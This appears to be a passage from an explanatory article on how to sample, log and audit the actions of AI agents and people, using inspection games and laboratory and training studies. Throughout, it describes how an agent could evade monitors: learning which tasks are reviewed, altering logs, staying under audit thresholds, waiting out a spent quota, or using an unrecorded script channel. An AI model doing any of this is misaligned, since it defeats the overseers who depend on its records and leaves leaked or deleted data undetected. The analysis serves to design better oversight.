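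### Why the draw should come after the action

If the company draws its 1% at midnight from the day's closed log, an agent working at noon may know the rate, but it cannot find out which actions will be selected because nobody has selected them yet. If the company instead makes the draw at the start of each task, the result exists while the agent works, perhaps in a settings file or as a marker attached to the task. The company then has to keep the result secret, because an agent that learns it can behave well only on the selected tasks.

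The result of the draw has to be unpredictable until the log has closed. Some tracing software selects records by a calculation on each task's identification number, so that every machine reaches the same decision. Anyone who knows the number and the formula can work out the result beforehand, even if the software doesn't run the calculation until midnight. Using random numbers generated after the log has closed prevents this. The company also needs to protect the log against later changes, because an agent that finds out which entries will be reviewed could alter them.

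Late review cannot stop a harmful action. If an agent deletes a customer database at noon, a reviewer who reads about it the next day can only help repair the damage. Irreversible actions need a check before they happen, however many resources that takes. Late review also deters only if someone can still penalize the agent, which is doubtful for a contractor who has left or an AI agent whose run has ended.

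### Other ways to save

The oldest alternative in large computer services is to sample at the start. In 2010 Google's engineers described Dapper, a system that follows a request through the many machines that handle it. In their tests, tracing every request made responses about 16% slower on average, while tracing one in 1,024 made no measurable difference, and Dapper's first production version used that lower rate. Sampling works well for finding faults, because a fault that matters in a busy service will happen again, but it works badly for rare violations. At Dapper's rate, a single violation by an agent has a 99.9% chance of going unrecorded, and the missing record can't be recovered later.

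OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard for such tracing, calls this method head sampling. It also describes tail sampling, in which software looks at most or all of a trace before deciding whether to keep it. A company can then keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long, and discard most of the rest. This can miss a violation that looks like ordinary work, such as an agent sending a customer list to the wrong address without causing an error or delay. If the company also keeps a random share of the ordinary traces, it has some chance of keeping the trace of such a violation.

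Tail sampling also has to store traces until it decides which to keep. By default, OpenTelemetry's standard collector waits 30 seconds after a trace begins before deciding, which is long enough for a web request. Some of the agents in the July incident ran for days, so a decision after 30 seconds would have been based on almost none of what they did.

Deleting logs sooner saves storage without recording fewer events, but it fails when an intrusion is discovered late. Sekar and colleagues point out that intruders often remain undetected for many months. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers an intrusion after six weeks, it has lost the logs from the first 12 days of the intrusion, which probably show how the intruder got in.

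Companies can also save on review by reserving their strongest monitor for traffic that a cheaper one flags as risky. If the cheap monitor flags 70% of violations and the strong one detects 95% of those, together they catch 66.5%. Even a perfect strong monitor would raise this only to 70%, because it never receives the traffic that the cheap one rated safe. Sending the strong monitor a random sample of that traffic will catch few of the missed violations, but it lets the company estimate how many there are and decide whether to replace the cheap monitor.

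### A log that cost extra

In 2023 a hacking group affiliated with China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into Microsoft Exchange Online e-mail accounts. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Accused of Cascade of Errors in 2013 Chinese Outlook Attack* (2024), whose headline misdates the attack, reports that the accounts belonged to 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group had access to some of them for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the US State Department alone.

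The State Department detected suspicious e-mail activity on 15 June 2023. According to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, an in-house rule called "Big Yellow Taxi" set off alarms the next day. The rule searched the MailItemsAccessed log, which records when somebody opens a message. At the time, Microsoft included this log only in its more expensive audit tier, which the State Department had bought. A customer on the cheaper tier could have suffered the same intrusion without having the entries that revealed it. Besides the log, the department also needed the rule it had written to search it.

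In July 2023 Microsoft announced that standard-tier customers would get detailed logs of e-mail access at no extra charge. It also doubled their default retention period from 90 days to 180. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the intrusion, concluded in its 2024 report that Microsoft's lax security practices had contributed to it. The board recommended that cloud companies include a minimum level of audit logging in their standard service at no extra charge. Its reasoning fits the arithmetic above. If recording is cheap and a missing record is expensive, charging separately for logs encourages customers to save money by going without records they may later need.

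### What European law requires

The law will set a minimum for some AI systems. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation.

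Among high-risk systems, Article 12 specifies what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The article sets no review rate for any system. A company's internal coding agent may well fall outside the high-risk categories.

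The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the original dates. One reason was a delay in preparing the technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

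*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a separate provision, Article 19, sets a minimum retention period of six months. It also treats logging that only samples events as a compliance gap. This is the paper's classification, not a court's, but it favours recording everything and sampling at review. A company that samples when recording would have to argue that the events it left out were irrelevant, with no record of them to support its case.

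## How often to record a single channel

A company that reviews 1% of an agent's actions deters a violation only if the penalty is more than 100 times the gain. If the penalty is smaller, the company has to review more, and a simple inspection game shows how much more. In this game, inspecting an action means recording and reviewing it.

### Solving the inspection game

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe the game using the agent's gain (*g*) and penalty (*P*), the cost of an inspection (*k*), and the value to the overseer of catching a violation (*r*). Suppose *g* is 10, *P* is 50, *k* is 1 and *r* is 20. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the overseer's second.

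| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | −40, 19 | 10, 0 |
| Agent complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

As in the smaller game described earlier, both sides choose at random. A player chooses at random only if its two moves are worth the same to it; otherwise it would always pick the better one.

Let *x* be the probability that the agent violates. An inspection brings in *xr* on average and costs *k*, so the overseer is indifferent when:

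*x* = *k*/*r*

Let *y* be the probability that the overseer inspects. A violation is worth *g* − *yP* to the agent, so the agent is indifferent when:

*y* = *g*/*P*

With the numbers above, the overseer inspects 20% of the time and the agent violates 5% of the time.

The reward *r* can be a reduction in loss instead of a bonus. If the overseer loses 25 from a missed violation and 5 from a caught one, catching it reduces the loss by 20, and the two probabilities stay the same.

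### The penalty paradox

Each side's probability depends only on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty doubles to 100, the inspection rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the agent still breaks the rules 5% of the time.

To see why, suppose the penalty doubles to 100 while the overseer inspects 20% of the time. A violation is now worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10, so the agent stops violating. The overseer then finds no violations and inspects less often. Once the inspection rate drops below 10%, the agent again gains by violating. Violations then rise to 5%, where inspecting is worthwhile again.

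The heavier penalty does not save the overseer money. If a missed violation costs the overseer 25 and a caught one costs 5, it loses an average of 1.25 per opportunity to violate, both before and after the penalty increases. The overseer spends less on inspections after the increase, but the additional violations it misses exactly offset the savings.

The political scientist George Tsebelis made the game famous in 1989. Ishikawa and Fontanari recount that he used it to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as if they were part of nature. A driver who considers only how likely the police are to catch speeders makes this mistake, because the police adjust to how many people speed.

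According to the formula, violations fall if inspections become cheaper or catches become more valuable. Halving *k* in the example would cut the violation rate to 2.5%. A larger fine also lowers the equilibrium violation rate if the overseer keeps the money, because each catch is then worth more. This is the case in the general version of the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, where the inspector collects the fine. However, an overseer who depends on fines for income has a reason to prefer violations to compliance.

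### Committing to a rate

The paradox arises only if the overseer decides afresh each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. If the overseer commits to inspecting 21% of the time, whatever it finds, the agent's expected payoff from a violation is 10 − 0.21 × 50 = −0.5, so the agent complies. The overseer then loses 0.21 per opportunity, all from inspections, compared with 1.25 without the commitment.

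A heavier penalty now lets the overseer inspect less often. With *P* at 100, it can commit to an inspection rate of 11% instead of 21% and still deter every violation, which cuts its inspections by nearly half.

The rate should be slightly above *g*/*P* because at exactly *g*/*P* the agent is indifferent between complying and not complying. Michael Maschler, who studied such commitments in 1966, assumed that an indifferent agent would comply. Von Stengel shows that this assumption matters little, since an arbitrarily small increase in the overseer's rate is enough to secure compliance.

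A company could commit to a rate by writing it into the program that selects actions for review and requiring senior approval to lower it. Reviewers may want to lower the rate after months of finding nothing.

The agent also has to believe that the inspections are happening. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a firm that does not know whether its inspector can audit regularly. Each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector cannot.

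Suppose an agent believes there is an 80% chance that its overseer inspects in 40% of periods, and a 20% chance that the overseer can manage only 5%. It expects an inspection rate of 33%, which is above the 20% needed to deter it. After four periods without an inspection, it should believe there is only about a 39% chance that the overseer is the more capable type, and the rate it expects falls to about 19%. If it considers only the current period, it will now violate. Even the more capable type has a 13% chance of going four periods without inspecting.

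Lukyanov proves that after a long enough run of missed audits, every firm that weighs gain against penalty will violate, even though a capable inspector is by then trying as hard as it can. Each missed audit further lowers the firm's expectations. The proof does not show that such a run will happen, and the required run can be very long when firms care a great deal about the future.

An audit that finds nothing can reverse the process, because it proves that the inspector is able to audit. An overseer therefore has some reason to tell the agent about such audits. The overseer can also improve its worst case. If the two possible rates in the example were 36% and 21% instead of 40% and 5%, the agent would still start with an expected rate of 33%, but no run of missed inspections could bring that expectation below 21%.

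### Imperfect review and weak penalties

If a reviewer recognises a violation only with probability *d*, the lowest rate at which violation stops paying becomes:

*g*/(*dP*)

This is the deterrence rate. In the example, it rises from 20% to 25% when *d* is 0.8. If the overseer makes no commitment, the violation rate also rises, from 5% to 6.25%, because each inspection is less likely to catch a violation.

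No recording rate below 1 deters the agent if *dP* is no larger than *g*. Kolokoltsov and colleagues exclude this case from their game by assuming that the expected fine for someone under inspection exceeds the expected profit, but real overseers cannot rely on this assumption. In the example, if the reviewer recognises only 15% of violations, the expected penalty is 7.5 even when the company inspects every action, which is less than the agent's gain of 10.

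The same problem arises with a perfect reviewer if the penalty is smaller than the gain. Suppose a contractor can sell a stolen file for $10,000, and the worst the company can do is withhold a final payment of $6,000. The contractor gains $4,000 even if the company is certain to catch the theft. Recording more will not help, so the company has to raise the penalty, reduce the gain or block the action.

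If the overseer can recover the full gain and impose a fine of the same size, *P* is twice *g*, and an inspection rate just over 50% deters the agent. If the overseer only recovers the gain, the agent loses nothing by trying, whatever the inspection rate.

The overseer usually has to guess the gain *g*, and the deterrence rate rises in proportion to it. An overseer who thinks *g* is 10 but finds 15 plausible should inspect 30% of the time instead of 20%, at least if missing a violation is much worse than doing an extra inspection.

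### What a penalty means for an AI agent

A penalty can affect a language model through the text it reads or through its training. The fines in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment worked through text, since the models only read about them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests how well models respond to audit incentives. The models chose among several reports, one truthful and others distorted, under different audit policies. When the instructions listed the expected payoff of each report, the models almost always chose the one with the highest payoff. When the instructions only described the audit policy, the models chose the truthful report much less often.

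An overseer should therefore not assume that a model will work out the deterrence rate itself. Telling the model its expected payoffs makes the incentive clearer, but it may also lead the model to treat breaking the rule as acceptable if it takes the penalty. Okamoto and colleagues suspected that named fines had this effect.

The same work gives a reason not to let the agent's reports determine what gets audited. Across 600 simulated cases, auditing in proportion to the agent's report made suppression the agent's best choice in 26% to 40% of them, depending on the scoring rule. When 10% of the auditing ignored the report, truthful reporting was the best choice in 98.4% of cases.

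In Agarwal and colleagues' training method, the answering model (the "solver") receives one reward if the auditing model (the "auditor") does not check its answer or finds it acceptable, and a lower reward if the auditor finds it bad. The difference between these rewards is the penalty, *P*. The gain, *g*, is whatever advantage training otherwise gives bad answers, such as higher ratings for confident guesses than for admissions of ignorance. If that advantage is 0.2 and the two rewards are 1 and −1, training favours good answers when the auditor checks more than 10% of all answers.

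Under this definition, a penalty exists only if the verdict feeds back into training. If a company logs a deployed model's violations but never uses them to change the model, *P* is zero, although the company can still restrict what the model is allowed to do. The model may keep behaving well because of habits it acquired in training, but the company's current inspection rate does nothing to maintain those habits.

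The paradox also appears in Agarwal and colleagues' game, because the auditor is a model in training too. The solver's equilibrium rate of bad answers depends only on the auditor's rewards, including its penalty for false alarms. If the auditor gains 20 for a catch and loses 1 for each check, the solver answers badly 5% of the time. Adding a penalty of 4 for a false alarm raises this to about 21%, because checking is now worthwhile only when bad answers are more common. Companies that punish reviewers for false alarms should expect a similar increase in bad work.

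To avoid this trap, Agarwal and colleagues vary the rewards as the two models learn. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter coding model, with one copy writing programs and another writing tests to expose mistakes. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards according to how well each had worked. The share of all attempts that produced a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, it stayed at about 60%. But each method had only one training run, and the model trained with the controller declined to answer more often. On a separate benchmark, it solved fewer problems in total than a model trained with a simple fixed reward. Because the experiment did not isolate the paradox, it is better evidence for adjusting rewards during training than for the paradox itself.

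In the simple theory, only the product of *y* and *P* matters, so a 2% chance of losing 50 deters as well as a 20% chance of losing 5. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that this did not hold in training. They trained a small model to score well with a reward model, a program that rates answers in place of a person. On a random share of answers, an audit replaced that rating with one from better reward models and penalized the answer if the original rating had been much too high. Judges then compared the trained model's answers with its answers from before this training.

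| Chance of an audit | Size of fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare, heavy fines barely improved on no audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference between rare and frequent audits to training, where a rare fine of 50 produces such a huge correction that a few unlucky answers dominate the update and the model gets an erratic signal. The frequent audits used ten times as many checks for a gain of about four percentage points, which may not be worthwhile if reviews are expensive. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

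Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a set amount. This worked about as well per audit as choosing answers at random. The model may have learned to stay just under the threshold, but the evidence was slight, and the difference from random audits could be due to chance. Random audits have no threshold to stay under, and their number does not change with the model's behaviour.

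### What people do in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports a test of the paradox on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from one another, and the other half were inspectors, each assigned to one potential thief in each of 30 rounds. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. Inspecting cost 5 points and catching a thief earned 10, so the predicted theft rate was 50%, whatever the penalty.

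The penalty was 6 points for half the rounds and 25 for the other half. The first experiment began with the low penalty and the second with the high one. The observed figures in the table are the range containing the middle half of the 15 round averages.

| | Predicted | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, penalty of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, penalty of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
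| Inspections, penalty of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, penalty of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The heavier penalty reduced inspections, but by much less than the theory predicts. It also reduced thefts, contrary to the theory. Inspectors kept inspecting more than they needed to, which made theft unprofitable under the heavier penalty. At an inspection rate of 40%, a theft lost 5 points on average.

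Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce these figures with simulated players. Players who learned accurately from experience produced the predicted rates on average, but players whose choices were about half calculation and half chance came much closer to the real participants. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they are imperfect strategists.

Under the heavier penalty, people still stole in a third to a half of cases, even though inspection rates were well above the deterrence rate of 20%. This was not a fair test of commitment, because nobody announced an inspection rate and participants saw only the decisions of those they were matched with. Still, an overseer of people would be wise to set a rate well above *g*/*P*.

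Slow learning may explain part of the gap. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports that people learn slowly in inspection situations, and likewise finds that higher punishment reduces both inspections and thefts. It also describes 196 participants in a theft game, so it probably uses the same data and should not count as a second confirmation.

A later experiment, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), changed the inspectors' incentives instead. Its 200 participants again played citizens who could steal and inspectors who could catch them. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as game theory predicts, but also led to more inspections, which it does not predict. This is encouraging for an overseer, because making inspections easier or catches more valuable should reduce violations whether people behave as game theory assumes or simply respond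 to their own incentives.

### What happens in simulated populations

Ishikawa and Fontanari get a more surprising result from a simulation of 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. At the start, half the citizens are criminals and half the inspectors inspect. Players meet at random, and a player may copy someone who is doing better. The simulation runs until everyone on each side behaves the same way.

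Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was very large. It also died out when the penalty was barely above the gain, and was most likely to take over when the penalty was moderate. With a very large penalty, criminals who get caught almost always reform, while inspectors change their habits slowly, so crime can disappear before inspectors stop inspecting. With a light penalty, crime stays profitable until nearly every inspector is inspecting. The last inspector who is not inspecting then tends to disappear by chance, and after that crime cannot survive.

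The light-penalty result is a poor guide to policy. It happens because players change strategy only by copying others, so once every inspector inspects, there is nobody left to copy who doesn't. A real audit department can reduce its inspections whenever it wants to save money. The model also makes a player's chance of copying depend on the largest payoff difference in the game, which is why a large penalty for citizens slows copying among inspectors.

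A second result is more relevant to overseers with few inspectors. When inspectors are very scarce compared with citizens, they change their behaviour much faster than citizens do, and the penalty stops mattering. If crime starts out rarer than *k*/*r*, inspecting brings a net loss on average, so inspectors quickly stop and crime spreads. If crime starts out more common than *k*/*r*, all the inspectors begin inspecting and crime disappears. In the model, a population that starts with little crime can therefore end up with more crime than one that starts with a lot.

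Here too, the outcome is permanent only because nobody can revive an abandoned habit. But an audit team can get stuck in a similar way if it closes a programme after a few years without findings and loses the staff and tools needed to restart it. A minimum inspection rate that does not depend on recent findings protects against this.

### How many checks it takes to find a violation

An overseer can inspect often enough to deter violations and still miss most of those that occur. At a 20% inspection rate, the overseer misses four out of five. If the agent is careless or cannot be penalized, the overseer needs to know how many actions to check to find at least one violation.

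Suppose that *D* of *N* actions are violations, and the overseer checks *n* of the *N* at random. Each violation has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping, so all of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)*ᴰ*. If the overseer will accept a probability *β* of missing them all, the number of checks is:

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

For 1,000 actions and a 5% chance of missing every violation, the formula gives these numbers.

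| Violations among 1,000 actions | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 1 | 950 |

When there are several violations, the formula slightly overestimates the chance of missing them all, because it doesn't account for the overseer never checking the same action twice. With ten violations and 259 checks, the exact chance is about 4.9%.

If violations are a fixed share of all actions, the number of checks needed hardly grows with the size of the log. When 1% of actions are violations, 259 checks are enough for 1,000 actions, and about 300 for a million. But if the million actions include only ten violations, the overseer has to check about 259,000.

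Imperfect review makes rare violations even harder to find. If the reviewer recognises each violation with probability 0.8, and its mistakes are independent, the overseer has to divide the number of checks needed under perfect review by 0.8. Ten violations among 1,000 actions then require 324 checks. For one violation, the formula gives 1,188 checks, more than the 1,000 actions available. Even if the overseer checks every action, it has a 20% chance of missing the violation.

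Random sampling therefore works well for finding repeated misconduct but poorly for finding a single grave act. A modest sample will soon catch an agent that leaks one customer record a day, but it will probably miss one that deletes the whole database once. The formula also treats *D* as fixed, but an agent that wants to avoid detection may be able to choose one large violation over ten small ones.

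Checking only a sample of actions does not reliably deter grave ones, because a single grave act often brings a large gain, while the penalty is limited, for example to dismissal or shutdown. An overseer should identify the actions that could do grave damage, check all of them and sample the rest.

### A fixed number of inspections over time

So far the overseer could inspect as often as it liked, but many overseers have a fixed number of inspections to spread over a month or a year. In the 1960s, the mathematician Melvin Dresher studied this problem for arms control, where a treaty might allow only a few visits. In Dresher's game, as Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe it, the other side violates the treaty at most once.

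In a simple example, an overseer can make one inspection over three periods, and an agent wants to commit one violation. The overseer gets +1 if it catches the violation, −1 if it misses it and 0 if there is none. The agent gets the opposite. In the first version, the agent can see whether an inspection has taken place.

Working backwards solves the game. If the overseer has used its inspection and any period remains, the agent violates safely and the overseer gets −1. If one period remains and the overseer still has its inspection, the overseer will inspect, so the agent complies and the overseer gets 0. With two periods and one inspection left, the overseer does best by inspecting immediately with probability 1/3, and its average payoff is −1/3.

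These results supply the overseer's payoffs for the first of the three periods.

| | Agent complies now | Agent violates now |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer inspects now | −1 | +1 |
| Overseer waits | −1/3 | −1 |

If the overseer inspects with probability *p*, its average payoff is −*p* − (1 − *p*)/3 when the agent complies and *p* − (1 − *p*) when the agent violates. Both equal −1/2 when *p* is 1/4. Any other probability would let the agent choose the move that is worse for the overseer.

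Over the whole game, the inspection falls in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/4 and in the third with probability 1/2. The last period is twice as likely as either earlier one because an inspection there leaves no unguarded periods after it.

If the agent cannot see past inspections, the overseer can pick one of the three periods at random. Whichever period the agent chooses, the overseer catches it with probability 1/3, so the overseer's average payoff is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. Letting the agent see the inspections therefore lowers this payoff by 1/6. An agent that can see them can wait until the inspection is over. Half the time the inspection comes in the first two periods, and the agent can then violate without risk.

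The overseer does worse when the agent can see inspections, but the difference is smaller in longer games. Von Stengel's general formula gives the overseer a payoff of about −0.55 for three visible inspections over twelve months, compared with −0.50 if the agent cannot see them.

The overseer may not know how many violations the agent intends, or whether some have already succeeded. Von Stengel proves that neither affects the best inspection probabilities, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. If the agent in the three-period game wants to commit two violations, the overseer should still inspect in the first period with probability 1/4, although its average payoff falls from −1/2 to −3/4.

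Commitment also helps here if catching a violation still gives the overseer a negative payoff. Suppose the overseer's payoff from a caught violation is −0.5 instead of 1, while the agent's payoffs stay the same. Without commitment, the overseer's average payoff is −0.8. If it commits to the probabilities above, the agent complies as long as the inspection is unused, and the overseer's average payoff rises to −0.5.

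But this compliance only delays the violations. In von Stengel's model, once the budget is visibly spent, the agent violates in every remaining period until it has committed all the violations it intended. An audit team that publicly uses up its yearly quota by October records nothing in November and December.

The overseer can avoid this by hiding whether it has used its inspections, which is easier when it reviews logs than when it sends inspectors to a site. It can also replace the fixed number of inspections with a fixed rate. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections and use a public random device to decide when they happen. In the three-period game, the overseer could inspect with an independent one-in-three chance each period. It would still make one inspection on average, but the agent could never rule out an inspection in the current period,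 so the overseer's payoff would be −1/3 even if the agent saw every past inspection.

The drawback is an unpredictable workload. The overseer would make no inspections about 30% of the time and two or three about 26% of the time, so it would need some spare capacity. A one-in-three chance of inspection also would not deter the agent. The agent gains 1 from a successful violation and ends up at −1 if caught, so *g* is 1, *P* is 2, and the deterrence rate is one-half. To stop the violation altogether, the overseer would have to inspect with a probability slightly above one-half in every period, which would average about one and a half inspections instead of one.

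## Dividing a recording budget among several channels

An overseer who wants to deter violations on several channels must meet the deterrence rate on each, and the rates add up. Suppose a violation is worth 10 to a company's AI agent through file uploads, 6 through e-mail and 2 through chat, and the penalty *P* is 20 on all three channels. The deterrence rates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which total 0.9. If the channels carry equal traffic, the company needs enough reviewers to cover nine-tenths of one channel's traffic. It has enough to cover half of one channel's traffic, so its budget *B* is 0.5.

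The company can't deter the agent everywhere, but it can limit what the agent gains. Let *u* be the agent's payoff from its best violation. Since a violation on channel *i* is worth *gᵢ* − *yᵢP*, the following holds for every channel:

*u* ≥ *gᵢ* − *yᵢP*

The company has to choose recording rates that add up to no more than *B* and make *u* as small as possible. We assume for now that the agent knows the rates, commits one violation and picks the best route for it.

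### Making the best channels equally attractive

The table compares four ways to divide the budget.

| Division | Uploads | E-mail | Chat | Agent's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 6.67, by uploads |
| Everything on uploads | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6, by e-mail |
| In proportion to gain | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 4.44, by uploads |
| Equal payoffs | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 3, by uploads or e-mail |

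The last division can be found by starting with no recording. The agent would then use uploads and gain 10, so the first money should go to uploads. Spending 0.2 there lowers their value to the agent to 6, the same as e-mail. After that, the company has to lower both payoffs together, because the agent would use whichever was higher. Lowering both by one point costs 0.1, so the remaining 0.3 lowers them to 3. Chat is worth only 2 even without recording, so the agent ignores it, and money spent there would be wasted.

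No other division does better, because to bring *u* below 3 the company would need a rate above 0.35 on uploads and above 0.15 on e-mail, which would exceed its recording budget.

If the overseer covers *m* channels, the agent's payoff is:

*u* = (sum of the gains on those channels − *BP*) / *m*

Here that is (16 − 10)/2 = 3. The overseer has covered the right channels if each of them has a gain above *u* and every other channel has a gain of *u* or less.

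Each extra unit of budget reduces the agent's payoff by less than the one before. The first 0.2 reduces it from 10 to 6, the next 0.4 to 2, and the last 0.3 to 0.

Korzhyk and colleagues proved that, when any guard can cover any single target, the division that equalises the attacker's payoffs is the only best one, as long as no target needs a guard all the time. The recording rates depend on the agent's gains, not on the damage to the overseer. In one of their examples, three targets are equally attractive to the attacker, but catching the attacker is worth 1 to the defender at the first target, 2 at the second and 3 at the third. A defender who equalised its own payoffs would cover the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The attacker would choose the third, and the defender would get 6/11 on average. If the defender instead covers each target with probability 1/3, then very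 slightly reduces coverage of the third, the attacker still chooses the third, but the defender gets almost 1 on average.

The same adjustment lets the company choose where the remaining violations occur. If a violation by upload does more damage than one by e-mail, the company can set the recording rates at 0.36 for uploads and 0.14 for e-mail. The agent then gets 2.8 from uploads and 3.2 from e-mail, so it uses e-mail.

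### Turning the rates into a draw

If the company logs everything, it can review a random 35% of uploads and 15% of e-mails. If it can record only one route for the whole day, it can pick uploads on 35% of days, e-mail on 15% and neither on the remaining 50%.

With a larger budget, several draws can produce the same rates. In the terms used here, the attacker's gains in the four-target example by Xu and colleagues are 2, 2, 1 and 1 and the penalty is 3, so the deterrence rates are 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. These rates add up to 2, so the defender needs exactly two guards. The defender can protect the first two targets together two-thirds of the time and the last two together the rest of the time, or mix all six pairs. The choice matters only if the attacker can see part of the draw.

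### A channel that nobody can record

The company's agent can also run scripts. Suppose a violation by script is worth 4 to the agent, and the company has no usable record of what scripts do. The agent can now get 4 no matter how closely the company watches the other routes.

| Budget | Agent's payoff without scripts | Agent's payoff with scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
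| 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4 |

Recording rates of 0.3 on uploads and 0.1 on e-mail lower both payoffs to 4. That uses 0.4 of the budget, and the remaining 0.1 has no effect. If the company raised its budget to 0.9 in the hope of deterring every violation, it would waste more than half.

More generally, an agent that needs only one channel gets at least the gain on the best unrecordable channel. Recording the other channels helps only until the agent's payoffs on them fall to that level. A heavier penalty doesn't lower this minimum, because the agent can't be caught on an unrecordable channel, but it lets the overseer reach the minimum with fewer reviews.

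The company would do better to work on the scripts. If it closed that route, the agent's payoff would fall from 4 to 3 at the current budget. Narrowing the route, for example by limiting how much data a script can send, would work just as well if it reduced the gain to 3. If recording scripts took no more of the budget than recording the other routes, the agent's payoff would fall to 3.33, with recording rates of about 0.33 on uploads, 0.13 on e-mail and 0.03 on scripts.

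Poor records can also limit how far review lowers the agent's payoff. If reviewers recognise only 30% of violations by upload, the agent gets at least 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4 from uploads, even if the company reviews every one. Giving reviewers better records could bring the payoff below 4.

An overseer who has missed a channel will underestimate *u*. If the company didn't know about scripts, it would calculate a payoff of 3 and might spend more money to reduce that payoff, while the agent continued to get 4.

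### Choosing the penalty as well

So far the penalty has been fixed. In *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013), the overseer chooses it along with the recording rates. The main example is a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. A heavy penalty harms the hospital even if it is never imposed, because fearful employees are less productive. A dummy target, worth nothing to either side, represents the employee's choice to commit no violation.

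As in the simpler problem, the best rates either make a target exactly as attractive as the one the employee will choose or leave it uncovered. The best penalty is harder to find. Blocki and colleagues note that the overseer's result can get worse and then better as the penalty rises, so an overseer who raises it in small steps may stop too early.

The company's three recordable routes show how this can happen. Suppose the company loses 25 from a missed violation and 5 from a caught one. It also loses 0.1 for each unit of penalty, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. When two routes tie, the company adjusts the rates slightly so that the agent picks uploads, where it is most likely to be caught.

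| Penalty | Rates for uploads, e-mail and chat | Agent's payoff | Loss from violations | Cost of the penalty | Company's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.35, 0.15, 0 | 3 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| 30 | 0.3, 0.167, 0.033 | 1 | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| 40 | Just above 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | 0, complies | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With no penalty, the agent has no reason to avoid being caught, so it keeps using uploads and the company catches it half the time. A penalty of 20 gives the agent a reason to avoid the route with the most recording, so the company has to move some of its budget to e-mail and catches fewer violations. The loss keeps growing until the penalty passes 36, when the budget is enough to deter the agent on all three routes. The cheapest penalty that deters it is just above 36 and costs the company about 3.6.

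If the company couldn't impose a penalty above 30, having no penalty would be the best option in the table. This assumes that every agent has the same gains. If gains vary, a penalty of 20 would at least deter the agents who have the most to lose and the least to gain.

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) also lets the overseer set a different penalty for each target. It proves that the best penalty for the target the attacker chooses is always zero, because a penalty there would only cost money and make the attacker more likely to go elsewhere. An employer would find such a rule hard to defend, since it leaves the most common violation unpunished.

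False accusations are another reason to avoid heavy penalties. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a firm that audits the information applicants give it. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers the opposite, even when both policies deter applicants equally well. The paper also finds that total welfare is highest at the audit level that just deters cheating, because auditing beyond that level falsely accuses more honest people without preventing any more cheating.

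### Agents who settle on the worst equilibrium

Calculations like these often assume that an agent with two equally good options picks the one the overseer prefers. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes the opposite. In its model, an agency pays people according to what they report about themselves and audits some of the reports. Once the agency has announced its audit rates, people settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency.

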